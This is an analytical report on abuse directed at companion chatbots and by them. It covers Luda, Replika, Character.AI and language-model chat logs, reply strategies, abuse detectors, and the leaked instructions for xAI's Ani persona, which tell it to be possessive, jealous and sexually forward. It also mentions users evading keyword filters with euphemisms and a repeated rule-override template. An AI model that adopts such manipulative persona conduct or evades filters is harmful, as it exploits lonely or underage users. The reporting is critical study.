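Participants also had to predict what their partner would do, which helps to separate exploitation from self-protection. Someone who defects while expecting the partner to cooperate is exploiting them, whereas someone who expects the partner to defect may just be protecting themselves.

Participants cooperated most with partners labelled female (58.6% of the time) and least with those labelled male (39.7%). But 48.6% of defections against female partners were exploitative, compared with 18.4% of those against male partners. Exploitation was most common against AI partners labelled female. Because only the labels differed, this is good evidence that a female label can change how people treat an AI.

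Participants seem to have exploited female partners more often because they expected them to cooperate more often, which gave participants more chances to take advantage. Across all games, with human and AI partners combined, participants exploited female partners about 20% of the time (41.4% × 48.6%) and male partners about 11% of the time (60.3% × 18.4%). They expected cooperation in about 73% of games with female partners and 40% of games with male partners. When they expected cooperation, they exploited the partner about 28% of the time, whether the label was male or female.

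If the same is true of companion chatbots, a persona's niceness could matter as much as its gender, and a male bot as obliging as XiaoIce might get much the same treatment. This is a guess, because Bazazi and colleagues measured choices in a game where insults weren't possible. Their result does show that an average can hide opposite reactions to a female persona, with some users treating it better than a male one and others treating it worse.

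Male participants cooperated with AI partners 42.7% of the time and with human partners 47.9%, mainly because they exploited the AI more. Women cooperated about equally with both.

Researchers can now use a language model to change the gender of a bot that people talk to. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant had five text conversations with the same model, either GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Before each conversation, the researchers randomly set how masculine or feminine the model should act, and afterwards the participant rated its gender on a seven-point scale. The experiment measured how people perceived the model's gender, not how they treated it, but the same set-up would work for studying abuse if researchers also counted insults and harassment, and if participants forgot for long enough that they were being observed.

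### Luda's first three weeks

Scatter Lab launched Luda on 23 December 2020. Some male users started sexual conversations with it almost immediately, according to DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021). On 30 December, a post about sexualising the bot appeared on Arca.live, a forum used mostly by men, and people then shared guides to making Luda respond to sexual commands. By 8 January, Choi reports, an online community had filled with such posts, and users were calling Luda degrading sexual names. Scatter Lab suspended the bot on 11 January, 19 days after the launch.

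Organised abuse took a week to become visible, and the company kept the bot running for another 12 days. Oh notes that the company stopped only when the controversy had spread to the leak of private messages. Without that leak, the abuse might have gone on for much longer.

Scatter Lab had banned sexual keywords before launch, and Kim said it kept adding ones it had missed. Users got around the list with euphemisms. This makes abuse harder to measure as well as to prevent, because a company that counts only banned words will record less abuse when users switch to other words, even if the users are just as abusive as before.

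None of these reports gives the share of Luda's users who abused it. The best available count is in *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (2022), by Cho, Kim and colleagues. They collected 639 posts from a Luda fan forum on DC Inside, a South Korean site similar to Reddit, between 1 and 8 January 2021. Each post had a title and a screenshot of a chat with Luda. Three researchers first classified what users revealed about themselves in the chat.

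| What the user revealed | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 345 | 54% |
| Positive thoughts or feelings | 150 | 23% |
| Negative thoughts or feelings | 81 | 13% |
| Facts about themselves | 63 | 10% |

The negative posts include insults and sarcasm towards Luda, but also criticism of its mistakes and expressions of bad moods unrelated to it, so the 13% is not a rate of abuse.

The researchers then compared the user's attitude in the chat with the attitude in the post's title. They called 104 posts (16%) "double-faced", meaning that the user was friendly to Luda in the chat but negative or mocking when sharing the chat on the forum. Another 13% were negative in both places and 8% were positive in both. For most of the rest, they could not tell what the user really thought.

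The double-faced posts show why it is risky to measure abuse from chat logs alone. A user may flirt politely with a bot to coax something embarrassing out of it, and a filter for insults would miss this. The ones who revealed nothing about themselves had usually asked malicious questions about sexism and other social issues. But the researchers agreed least on this category, with a kappa (a score much like alpha) of 0.45, compared with 0.72 for positive self-disclosure.

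The 16% figure can't be applied to all of Luda's users. People post screenshots of chats that are funny, shocking or touching, not routine ones. Luda had 80 million conversations within days of its launch, according to Oh, or roughly 125,000 for every post in the study. The forum was also a fan community, and Cho and colleagues stopped collecting posts before a large wave of new users arrived. The posts show that a sizeable group treated fooling Luda as a game played in front of an audience, but some users wrote that Luda had given them a sense of connection they did not get from other people.

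### Replika and Character.AI

The evidence for Replika is much weaker. Anecdotes describe men insulting their Replika companions and sharing the exchanges online, but these can't show how common the behaviour is, and the users who post them may be exaggerating. Researchers have more often studied harassment of users by the app. Namvarpour (2025), for example, studied users who felt that Replika had sexually harassed them.

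Luka, the company behind Replika, could use its logs to compare the abuse received by companions of different genders, since they run on the same software. But users choose their companion's gender. If female companions received more abuse, this could be because of their gender, or because people who want to abuse a companion tend to create a woman.

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0% of the sessions, and "risky and dark" role-play, with illicit or taboo scenarios, appeared in 30.7%.

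The 30.7% is not a measure of abuse. A user who threatens a gangster in a crime story is playing along with the character's writer, and a user who flirts with a character written as a romantic partner is using it as intended. The same messages might well count as harassment if sent to Luda, which Scatter Lab presented as a friend. A company has to define abuse for its own persona before counting it, or a romantic app will look worse than a friendly one.

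Donated chats probably also contain less abuse than average, because people who regularly degrade a chatbot are unlikely to give the logs to a university.

### What users send to language models

The largest recent count of user mistreatment covers general language models, not companions. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. Most of the conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare models, and the models generally had no persona.

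Two automatic detectors checked the users' messages. The first searched for phrases that signal insults, threats, sexual coercion or attempts to override the model's rules. The second was OpenAI's moderation system, which looks for harmful content of any kind. In total, 4.96% of the messages triggered at least one detector.

Most of these flagged messages did not abuse the model. In a sample of messages that the first detector flagged for profanity, only 11.5% were hostile to the model. Many messages that the moderation system flagged asked for offensive text about somebody else. After correcting for such mistakes, the researchers estimated that 0.90% of messages mistreated the model, and that about half of the mistreatment was pressure to break its rules or produce sexual content, rather than insults or threats.

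One of the researchers also read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found that 4 were mistreatment in the broad sense. This sample is too small to correct the estimate, but it shows that 0.90% is not an upper limit.

Even this low rate of 0.90% would mean 720,000 abusive messages in a few days if Luda's 80 million conversations were single messages. That seems likely because they came from about 350,000 users.

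Zeng and colleagues also found that the share of conversations with harassment ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Most of the difference appeared in users' first messages, before the model had said anything. Harassment in first messages varied 36-fold between models, or 15-fold excluding repeated prompts, compared with less than 7-fold in later messages. So the difference came mainly from the people each model attracted, or from what they had already decided to try on it, rather than from the model provoking them.

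The same could happen with companion personas. An advertisement showing a scantily dressed 20-year-old could attract users who want to harass her and who would have ignored an older or less sexualised persona. A study of chat logs would then find more abuse of the young woman even if her age and gender didn't change how any individual user behaved. The company faces this abuse whatever its cause, but it matters less for society if the same people would otherwise have abused a different bot.

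Insults and threats also became more common as conversations went on. In conversations with at least 12 user messages, they rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. Companion chats are often much longer. XiaoIce conversations averaged 23 turns, and the Character.AI sessions that Zhang and colleagues collected averaged about 100 messages. If frustration keeps building, a companion could receive more insults per message than these models did. But a user enjoying a chat with a companion may not get frustrated the way someone trying to get code to work does.

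### A few abusive users or many

The rate of abuse per message doesn't show how many users are responsible. Suppose 1,000 users each send a companion 100 messages, and 5% of the 100,000 messages are abusive. Those 5,000 messages could come from 50 users who send nothing but abuse, or from all 1,000 users sending five each.

If there are 50 abusers, the company can warn them, restrict them or close their accounts, and nearly all the abuse will stop. If everybody is occasionally abusive, it can't ban them all. ConvAbuse's finding that much abuse is sexual would then apply to ordinary users and not only to a hostile minority, and the bot's replies to abuse would matter much more, because every user would see them.

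Which of the two cases holds also affects how much a comparison between personas can show. A second, male persona might have just as many users and messages, but with only 4% of the messages abusive. If messages were independent, the gap between 5% and 4% would be about 11 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), which is too large to put down to chance. But if the abuse comes from people who send nothing else, the company is comparing 50 abusers with 40. That gap is only about 1.1 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

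Few of the published studies can show whether abuse comes from many users or from a few who send a lot of it. Zeng and colleagues could not link conversations by the same user. They found that 37% of the messages their first detector flagged were exact copies of earlier ones, and that one template for overriding a model's rules appeared 191 times. One person may have pasted the template repeatedly, or many people may have copied it from the same website. The 104 double-faced posts about Luda could likewise come from 104 people or from a few regulars. A company can count abusive users by account number, so a reviewer should ask what share of users sent any abuse and what share of all abuse came from the worst 1% of users.

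### Age apart from gender

There is much less evidence about age. None of these studies compared a younger persona with an older one of the same gender. The personas that caused the best-known controversies were both young and female, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of age and gender. Lee Jae-woong's claim that a woman of Luda's age easily becomes a target is plausible, given how people treat young women, but nobody seems to have tested it on chatbots.

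A persona's youth could affect the abuse she draws for several reasons. Users might see a 20-year-old as less powerful than a 45-year-old and feel freer to bully her. They might find her more attractive, in which case a glamorous picture of an older woman would draw similar remarks. The gap between the persona's age and the user's might matter more than the persona's age itself. Most of Luda's users were teenagers, and to a 15-year-old, a 20-year-old student is older and probably more experienced.

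To separate age from gender, a company would need at least four personas with the same software and personality. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Users who send any abuse | Aged 20 | Aged 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 9% | 5% |
| Man | 4% | 3% |

Here, making the woman older reduces abuse by 4 percentage points, while making the man older reduces it by only 1. Changing the persona from a woman to a man reduces abuse by 5 points at age 20 but by only 2 at 45. Youth and femininity together would therefore add more abuse than the sum of their separate effects. A company that tested only the young woman and the young man would conclude that gender was the whole problem, and would miss that making the woman older removes most of the extra abuse.

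### Testing a persona before launch

Published figures range from under 1% of messages to more than a quarter of a sample chosen for its abuse, so a company can't look up a rate for its own persona and would have to measure it in a pilot. The simplest way is to randomly assign new users to one of two personas that differ only in gender or age, and compare how many users in each group send any abuse.

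For a good chance (80%) of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of users needed for each persona is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users who abuse each persona. If 8% abuse the young woman and 5% abuse the alternative, the company needs about 1,060 users for each. The 2,000 or so people in Luda's pilot would nearly have been enough for this test. A smaller difference takes many more users: to tell 6% from 5%, the company would need more than 8,000 for each persona.

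Random assignment can't measure how a persona affects who signs up. Everyone in the pilot has signed up for the same app, so the test can show whether a young female persona provokes more abuse from the same kind of user, but not whether her picture in an advertisement will attract more abusive users. The company can estimate that second effect by running different advertisements for the same app and comparing the first messages from the people who respond to each.

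The company should also keep measuring abuse after launch. Luda's pilot lasted about six months and involved people who may have known that Scatter Lab was reading their messages. After the public launch, users started writing guides within a week. If Scatter Lab had tracked the share of users who sent abuse each day, and had people read a random sample of the messages that the filter let through, it would have learned early on whether the forum posts came from a handful of users or reflected a much wider problem.

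## Deciding how the bot answers abuse

A company can use a pilot to estimate how much abuse a persona will draw, but it still has to decide how the bot should respond. It can block certain words, make the bot deflect or play along, have it object or act hurt, warn the user, end the conversation, or suspend the account. The later options in this list are harder for a determined abuser to ignore, but they also do more harm to a user whom the software has wrongly judged abusive.

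### Blocking words

Luda's list of banned sexual words did not keep up with its users' euphemisms. Choi reported that chief executive Kim Jong-youn said the company had expected abuse and added that "it is impossible to block all inappropriate conversations with keywords".

The list failed because a keyword filter checks for particular words and can't interpret what a message means. Each time Scatter Lab added a word, users could make the same demand in innocent words that weren't listed. Song, Hong and colleagues, who studied 6.25 million pairs of messages and replies from the commercial chatbot SimSimi in *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, note that deliberate misspelling also defeats many of the filters that companies use. A much longer list would have blocked more innocent messages, since a teenager telling Luda that somebody had harassed her would need some of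 the same words as the harasser.

When a euphemism got past the filter, Luda could answer with a message a woman had written to her boyfriend. Oh thinks this is how Luda was able to respond to sexually abusive requests. Scatter Lab could have removed openly sexual replies from the response database, but a harmless reply could still become sexual, or a slur, when it followed certain questions.

Developers still limit what users can type. In August 2026 Spiral AI, which makes a chat game based on the *Atelier Ryza* series, warned players against exploiting loopholes to get explicit replies (Zotomayor, 2026, *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players*). A month later it announced restrictions on inputs "to protect the integrity of the character and series" (Zotomayor, 2026, *Atelier Ryza AI chatbot game developer to place restrictions on user inputs*). A company can evidently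 have purely commercial reasons to stop users degrading a character.

### Deflecting, playing along and objecting

Siri used to respond to being called a "bitch" with "I'd blush if I could", treating the insult as a compliment. Its answers about feminism were more guarded. When asked whether it was a feminist, it said it didn't really know. Oh describes internal Apple guidance, leaked in 2018, to "deflect", "inform" or not engage on such topics.

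In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) studied which kinds of reply to abuse people find appropriate. They searched 600,000 conversations with American customers for abuse and condensed what they found into 109 typical messages, most of them sexual. They sent these to 12 assistants and chatbots, including Siri and Alexa, and to five adult chatbots as a low benchmark. A group of 472 crowd workers rated the 2,441 replies by whether they would be acceptable in a workplace, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

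| Type of reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 |
| No reply | 0.445 |
| Joke that doesn't encourage more | 0.429 |
| "I don't know" | 0.429 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 |
| Changing the subject | 0.414 |
| Playing along | 0.408 |
| Flirting | 0.344 |
| Insulting the user | 0.341 |

Polite refusal came first, and flirting and insults came last. Most of the types in the middle were too close to tell apart.

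The best reply also depended on the message. Telling the user off ranked third as a reply to a sexual insult but eighth as a reply to a question about the bot's gender or sexuality. For sexual demands, raters slightly preferred a vague, evasive answer to a polite refusal. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes their lowest rating, while those aged 25 to 34 ranked them second. These age groups came from only 190 raters, so the differences are less certain than the overall ranking. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

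In 2018 the big companies' assistants seldom answered abuse with a polite refusal, the reply people liked best. Microsoft's Cortana did so 17% of the time and Alexa 2%, compared with 31% for Alley, a bot for language learners. Researchers trained one experimental model on Reddit posts after removing all those containing abusive words, yet 44% of its replies could pass for flirting. When told that the user loved pornography, it answered, "Please tell me more about that!", which would have been a fine reply to a harmless remark. Filtering the training data had removed the bad language but hadn't taught the model when to refuse.

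A workplace standard suits Luda, a friend to teenagers, better than it suits a romantic character such as Ani, whose buyers expect flirting. The raters only read the exchanges, so their scores don't show whether a polite refusal stops the abuse. Changing the subject often doesn't stop it, and Jabberwacky's users carried on when the bot tried this.

A companion can object without dropping its character. For The Asia Business Daily's article *High User Immersion on Scatter Lab's AI Platform 'Zeta'*, a reporter swore at a character on the comics site Naver Webtoon in 2025. The character replied that this was uncomfortable to hear and asked the reporter to be careful. On Scatter Lab's Zeta, which accepted users from age 14, characters swore at the reporter.

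### Acting hurt

A bot can also try to make the user feel bad. In 2019, Chin and Yi compared three styles of reply to verbal abuse: avoiding the subject, responding with empathy and hitting back. They recorded how users felt afterwards, because feelings such as guilt might eventually lead people to stop. Cercas Curry and Rieser support that aim but point out that the participants were not real abusers. Chin and Yi had told them to abuse the bot in a particular way, and people following instructions have little reason to feel guilty. Another team piloted a similar set-up and found that it made the conversations unnatural.

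People who actually abuse chatbots may react differently. Some members of the Luda forum were friendly to the bot to coax out something they could mock, and a reply that sounded hurt would have given them something to screenshot.

More recent evidence comes from chats with general language models. Zeng and colleagues studied about 721,000 cases in which a user wrote again after a model's reply, and found that the user was more likely to be hostile if the reply contained an apology. This held for both of their hostility detectors and for 20 of 23 models. It also held when they excluded refusals and conversations in which users had tried to override the model's rules.

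This doesn't prove that apologies provoke people, because models usually apologise after a mistake or a complaint, when the user is already annoyed. But when whole models are compared, the ones that apologised more received less hostility, perhaps because better-trained models apologise more and annoy people less. A company could settle this for its own bot by randomly giving abusive users either an apology or a calm refusal, then counting the abuse in their next few messages. Until then, an apology seems a poor default, because the bot has done nothing to apologise for and the habit fits the stereotype of a woman who puts up with anything.

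Having the bot act hurt has another drawback. It works best on people who are attached to the bot, including those who swore at it once after a bad day, and it implies that the bot has feelings, which companies such as Replika say their products do not have.

### How the persona changes the answer

A company that uses a language model may get a style of response it didn't choose. The word "girlfriend" or "husband" in the system prompt can change how the model responds to abuse, even if the prompt doesn't mention abuse.

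In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) tested this with five models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They told each model to be the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner, or gave it no persona. Then they presented statements from a questionnaire on domestic abuse and a list of signs of a controlling relationship. In one statement, the user admits getting upset because dinner wasn't ready.

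In one experiment, the model had to name the emotion it associated with a statement. When the statement was abusive, the largest Llama 3 model chose anger more often with a male persona than with a female or gender-neutral one, and distress more often with the latter two. When the model could use any word, it mostly answered with anger as a husband or without a persona, while its answers as a girlfriend tended towards hurt and fear. Across all the models, though, Grogan and colleagues found no significant evidence that personas generally followed gender stereotypes.

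Another experiment tested how easily the user could sway the model. The researchers asked whether each situation was abusive or controlling, which it always was, and in some versions the user suggested the right or the wrong answer. Their score simplifies to

influence score = (persona's gap ÷ gap without a persona) − 1

where the gap is the model's accuracy when the user suggests the right answer minus its accuracy when the user suggests the wrong one. Suppose the plain model gets 90% right with a good hint and 80% with a bad one, while the husband gets 95% and 65%. The gaps are 10 and 30 points, so the husband scores 2. A score of 0 means that the persona made no difference.

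In the Llama 3 models, male personas were swayed most on controlling behaviour and female personas least. Grogan and colleagues conclude that an AI boyfriend or husband may be more submissive and more open to abuse. In the Llama 2 models, by contrast, personas made the models less easily swayed than the plain model, but one of these models refused to answer nearly 90% of the questions about abuse. The score can also exaggerate small differences, because gaps of 2 and 6 points give the same result as gaps of 10 and 30. The models are also old and small by current standards, so the effect may not run in the same direction in a companion sold today.

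A persona's race can also matter. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied race-coded companions, whose prompts state their race outright. They created 300 personas that differed in race, gender, income and age, and had three models answer two psychological questionnaires as each persona. The Buss-Perry Aggression Questionnaire, scored from 29 to 145, includes items about getting into arguments and resorting to violence. The Submissive Behaviour Scale, scored from 16 to 80, includes items such as admitting to being wrong when one isn't. Each model answered each questionnaire three times per persona, for a total of 5,400 completed questionnaires.

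The table compares personas with a White man of the same age and income. The last row is the sum of the estimates for race, gender and the two combined.

| Extra points for submissiveness | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White woman | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Asian man | 5.9 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| Asian woman | 7.9 | 13.4 | 7.5 |

The prompts contained nothing about submissiveness, so a company that writes "Asian woman, 20" into a profile may get some without asking for it. Making the persona older wouldn't help much in these models, since personas aged 40 to 44 scored within about a point of those aged 20 to 24.

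All three models also made female personas less aggressive than male ones, but they differed on race. Ministral gave Indigenous personas 32.5 more points for aggression than White ones, while GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference between the two. Changing the underlying model can therefore change a character even when its profile stays the same.

However, questionnaire answers may not show how a bot behaves in conversation. When Wang and colleagues first had people act out ordinary scenes with a race-coded bot, such as meeting at a party, race made little difference, so they switched to questions based on the questionnaires. Their results are also partly at odds with those of Grogan and colleagues, whose female personas were the hardest to sway, though a persona can describe itself as meek and still recognise controlling behaviour. Neither study tested the personas in a long abusive chat,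 so a reviewer should send the same abusive messages several times to every persona a company offers and compare how often each one refuses, apologises or goes along.

### Warning, ending the conversation and suspending the user

All of the replies so far let the user carry on. Anthropic, which makes the general assistant Claude, has gone further by giving its Opus 4 and 4.1 models the ability to end "persistently harmful or abusive" conversations (Roth, *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’*). In October 2026 it also banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" (quoted in The A.V. Club, *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*). The policy targets people who abuse Claude repeatedly (Kimmins, 2026, *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*).

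Anthropic referred to Claude's "apparent distress" when it gave the model the ability to end chats. A companion company could copy the rule without sharing this concern. The rule covers only abuse that is both "sustained" and "needless", so it doesn't apply to a user who swears once, or to a novelist or safety tester who has a reason to write abusive messages.

Penalties can also increase in steps. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* describes more sensitive filters that the company may temporarily apply to people who keep breaking its rules. A companion app could first warn a user, then switch off romantic features for a week, and suspend the account only if the abuse continued.

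Ending a chat is riskier for a companion than for an assistant. People in a crisis sometimes swear at whoever is listening, and ending the chat at that moment could make things worse, so the software should check for signs of self-harm first. Suspension can also cut users off from months of conversation they value, so the company should tell them which messages led to it and offer a way to appeal.

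### Luda 2.0's detector and checklist

Scatter Lab brought Luda back in October 2022 with a model that detected abuse and a new system for penalising users, as Lee Seungjin reported. The company also planned to keep monitoring keywords and to make the penalties stricter.

The company based these measures on an ethics checklist it had developed with a government research institute. Cha reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum* that the company discussed a draft at a ministry forum in June 2022, and in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'* that Kim presented the final draft that August. The checklist follows the ten requirements of South Korea's national AI ethics guidelines, which include human rights, privacy, diversity, safety and accountability.

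Oh read the checklist line by line and found only one sentence about sexual harassment, in which Scatter Lab says it has "seriously considered" the controversy and is thinking about how to be a good influence on society. Oh objects that the company treated the affair as an engineering problem, and neither reconsidered the persona nor dealt with how users behave towards it. The criticism about the persona holds, since Luda came back as a female student in her twenties. But the penalty system is at least an attempt to deal with users' behaviour.

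It is hard to say whether it worked. Scatter Lab's published figure of 99.56% was the share of Luda's own replies that were safe, so it doesn't measure how well the detector recognised abuse. Lee Seungjin gives no figures for missed abuse, false alarms or penalised users. KISO (2023), a self-regulatory body for South Korean internet companies, later published ethics guidelines for chatbots with Scatter Lab's participation, but its members apply them voluntarily. Scatter Lab acknowledges in its *zeta Usage Policy (for English Version Users)* (2026) that Zeta "cannot be made completely free from deliberate misuse, such as repeated abuse".

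### When half the flags are wrong

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when most messages are harmless. Suppose users send 10,000 messages and 5% of them are abusive. The detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not abusive | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |

Of the 925 flags, 475 (51%) are wrong. If only 1% of messages were abusive, 85% of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

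Real detectors can do worse. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to check samples of the messages that their phrase detector had flagged. By that check, the flags were right for 73% of messages flagged as sexual coercion, 49% for threats and 30% for insults. When OpenAI's moderation system alone flagged messages for harassment or hate, 8% of them were aimed at the model. Requiring both detectors to agree raised this to 35%. Most of the remaining false alarms were profane erotica and role-play, which many companion apps sell.

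The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. If it only makes the bot answer more coolly, the 475 harmless messages get a slightly odd reply, but if it suspends the account, people who did nothing wrong lose access.

Suspending users by the number of flags they collect is hardest on those who send the most messages. Somebody who sends 100 harmless messages a day will collect about five false flags. If three flags in a day led to a suspension, and the errors fell at random, the company would suspend about 88% of such users on the first day. It would be fairer to limit the share of a user's messages that are flagged. The harmless user has about 5% of messages flagged, while somebody who is abusive half the time has about 47%, so a limit of 25% over the last 100 messages would separate them well.

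But the detector's errors cluster on certain users. It may repeatedly flag someone who swears affectionately or writes crime stories with the bot. So a person or a stronger model should read the flagged messages in context before the company suspends anyone. Human reviewers would see some very intimate conversations, so the company should tell users in advance that people may read their messages, and show reviewers only what they need.

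### Role-play between adults

An adult may want a scene in which a character is insulted, dominated or threatened, and a bot that broke off the scene to object would be misinterpreting the request. "Consensual" doesn't quite fit such a scene, because the user can agree to it and the company can agree to provide it, but the bot can't. Still, no real person is the target, and novels and films contain the same material. Scatter Lab offers adults on Zeta an "Unlimited Mode" for what it calls freer and more in-depth play.

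*Two Fundamental Questions in AI Ethics*, a 2022 Korean paper on the Luda dispute, argues that the two sides got stuck because they disagreed on a question older than chatbots, whether individual freedom or public restraint should come first. It also raises the question of whether developers are aiming for an AI that merely resembles a person or one that behaves as a decent person should. This second question bears directly on companion bots, because a friend who accepts any treatment isn't very convincing. A company that sells friendship therefore has a reason to let the bot refuse abuse even if no one is harmed.

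A company may not lose many customers if its bot refuses to go along with abuse. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023) compared moderated and unmoderated bots on the companion app Chai and found that, up to a point, users often preferred a system trained to encourage safe content. The experiment tested the bots' content in general, not their answers to abuse.

The case for refusing is strongest when the user hasn't asked for role-play. Luda, as a friend to mostly teenage users, should have declined all sexual talk. In a romantic app for adults, the company can reasonably allow rough role-play if it has checked the user's age, the character is clearly an adult, and the user has turned the mode on. This setting also helps the detector classify insults as part of a story. The bot should still drop the character if the user seems to be describing plans to abuse a real person.

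No mode should allow sexual scenes with characters who are minors. In October 2026 the Asia News Agency reported that Zeta had produced scenes of sexual violence involving such characters without requiring adult verification. A reviewer should therefore test these restrictions with an account that has not passed the age check, and include characters whose descriptions suggest school age without stating an age.

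## Setting limits on how the persona treats users

A companion can make unwanted advances as well as receive them. Its designers decide whether it flirts first, how it answers a refusal, and what it does when a user tries to leave. These decisions are usually hidden, but xAI's instructions for Ani became public almost as soon as the company released the character.

### What xAI told Ani to do

On 14 July 2025, the day Musk announced Ani, an X user posted what they said was its system prompt, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. The text is probably genuine. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quoted some of the same phrases that week as xAI's instructions. In August, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for Ani and several other characters.

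The copy of the prompt in *xAI Ani System Prompt* begins "You are Ani, you are 22, girly, cute." It adds a small-town childhood, a dog called Dominus and a taste for goth clothes. xAI told the model to play a girlfriend who is "CRAZY IN LOVE" with the user in a codependent relationship. She is extremely jealous and possessive, and expects the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". xAI also told the model to be sexually explicit, to "initiate most of the time", and to avoid asking whether users are comfortable with a topic, because this "feels unnatural".

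Together, the last two instructions leave it to the user to object. But the prompt has no instruction for a user who refuses, becomes upset or turns out to be 15. The closest instruction is to answer "Ok" or something similar when a user asks the model to be quiet. xAI may have had other safeguards outside the prompt.

Some instructions also conflict. The model is supposed to chat as if it had just met the user, yet behave like a committed girlfriend. If the user is rude, it is supposed to be cold and distant but also shout expletives. A language model may follow one instruction in one conversation and the other in the next, so a reviewer who tries each situation only once could easily misjudge how the model behaves.

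One user's experience closely matches the prompt. In *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, Carlos told Conger that he had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. When he told the character that he was married and wanted no more intimacy, Ani swore at him and expressed jealousy. He later deleted his chat history. This is only one man's account, but the model seems to have followed xAI's instructions, which were at fault.

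### How Ani rewards longer use

Users earn points for long conversations, for sharing their hopes and dreams, and for remembering earlier conversations, according to online guides that Conger cites. Higher levels unlock more sexual content, such as Ani stripping to lingerie. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, also describes notifications that invite users back, sometimes to continue a sexual scene, and "streaks" that unlock clothing for the characters.

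| Feature | How it encourages longer use |
|---|---|
| Points and levels | The user has to keep talking to see the next stage |
| Streaks | Staying away for a day means losing progress |
| Notifications | They reach a user who has already closed the app |
| Jealousy | It makes cooling the relationship unpleasant |
| Subscription | Having paid is a reason to come back |

Because personal disclosures earn points toward higher levels, a user who reaches the most sexual content has probably told the character a lot about themselves, and a character that seems to know them is harder to leave.

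Jealousy can also be mild. In Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature*, a reviewer recounts that when he returned after a break, Ani said time moved slowly without him. A friend might say this, and it is harmless once, but it becomes a problem when the persona says it to a lonely user after every absence.

At launch, only SuperGrok subscribers could use Ani, and a subscription cost $30 a month. That is $360 a year, about five times the annual price New York Magazine gave for Replika. SuperGrok also included a more capable general assistant, so the price doesn't show what people would pay for Ani alone.

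xAI had a reason to want long sessions. Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend conversing with Grok, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Like Microsoft's count of conversation turns, this measure doesn't distinguish time spent placating a jealous character from time spent enjoying the conversation. Former employees also told the newspaper that xAI released its sexualised companions as part of a push for relevance and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks of sexual material.

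In June 2026, Herald Corp relayed a report by The Information in which two former employees said adult material made up more than half of Grok's traffic. The figure covers images and videos as well as role-play, so Ani's share is unknown. But if it is roughly right, strict limits on sexual content would greatly reduce Grok's use.

### What has changed since the launch

By January 2026, free users had some access to the companions, and subscribers had more. Grok's app asked users for their age, and those who gave an age under 18 got only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. Apple's App Store rated the app 13 and up, compared with 12 and up at launch.

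Apple announced a bigger change in November 2026. Any app with a virtual companion that engages users in "sexual or romantic content" must carry an 18+ rating, even if the companion is only a small part of the app. Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends* (2026) reports that developers have until 12 January 2027 to declare such features. The rule seems to cover Grok, though Apple has not said how it will rate particular apps.

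The rule relies on developers to describe their products honestly. A company that calls its bot a friend could declare that it has no romantic content, and the rule would then work only if Apple noticed the bot flirting. The rating also doesn't cover websites, where teenagers can often find the same characters.

### The complaints about Replika

People who open Ani can at least guess what to expect, but many of Replika's users wanted a friend and received sexual advances. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied these users' complaints in reviews written on the US Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023.

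The researchers began with 154,315 reviews in English. They removed very short and very long ones, then used software to select those with a negative tone, which left 35,105. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the bot. Two people checked these and kept 800. A review could fall into several categories.

| What the review described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
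|---|---|---|
| Persistent advances | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety features that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual talk very early on | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

In 21 of the reviews, the writers identified themselves as minors. One said they were at elementary school.

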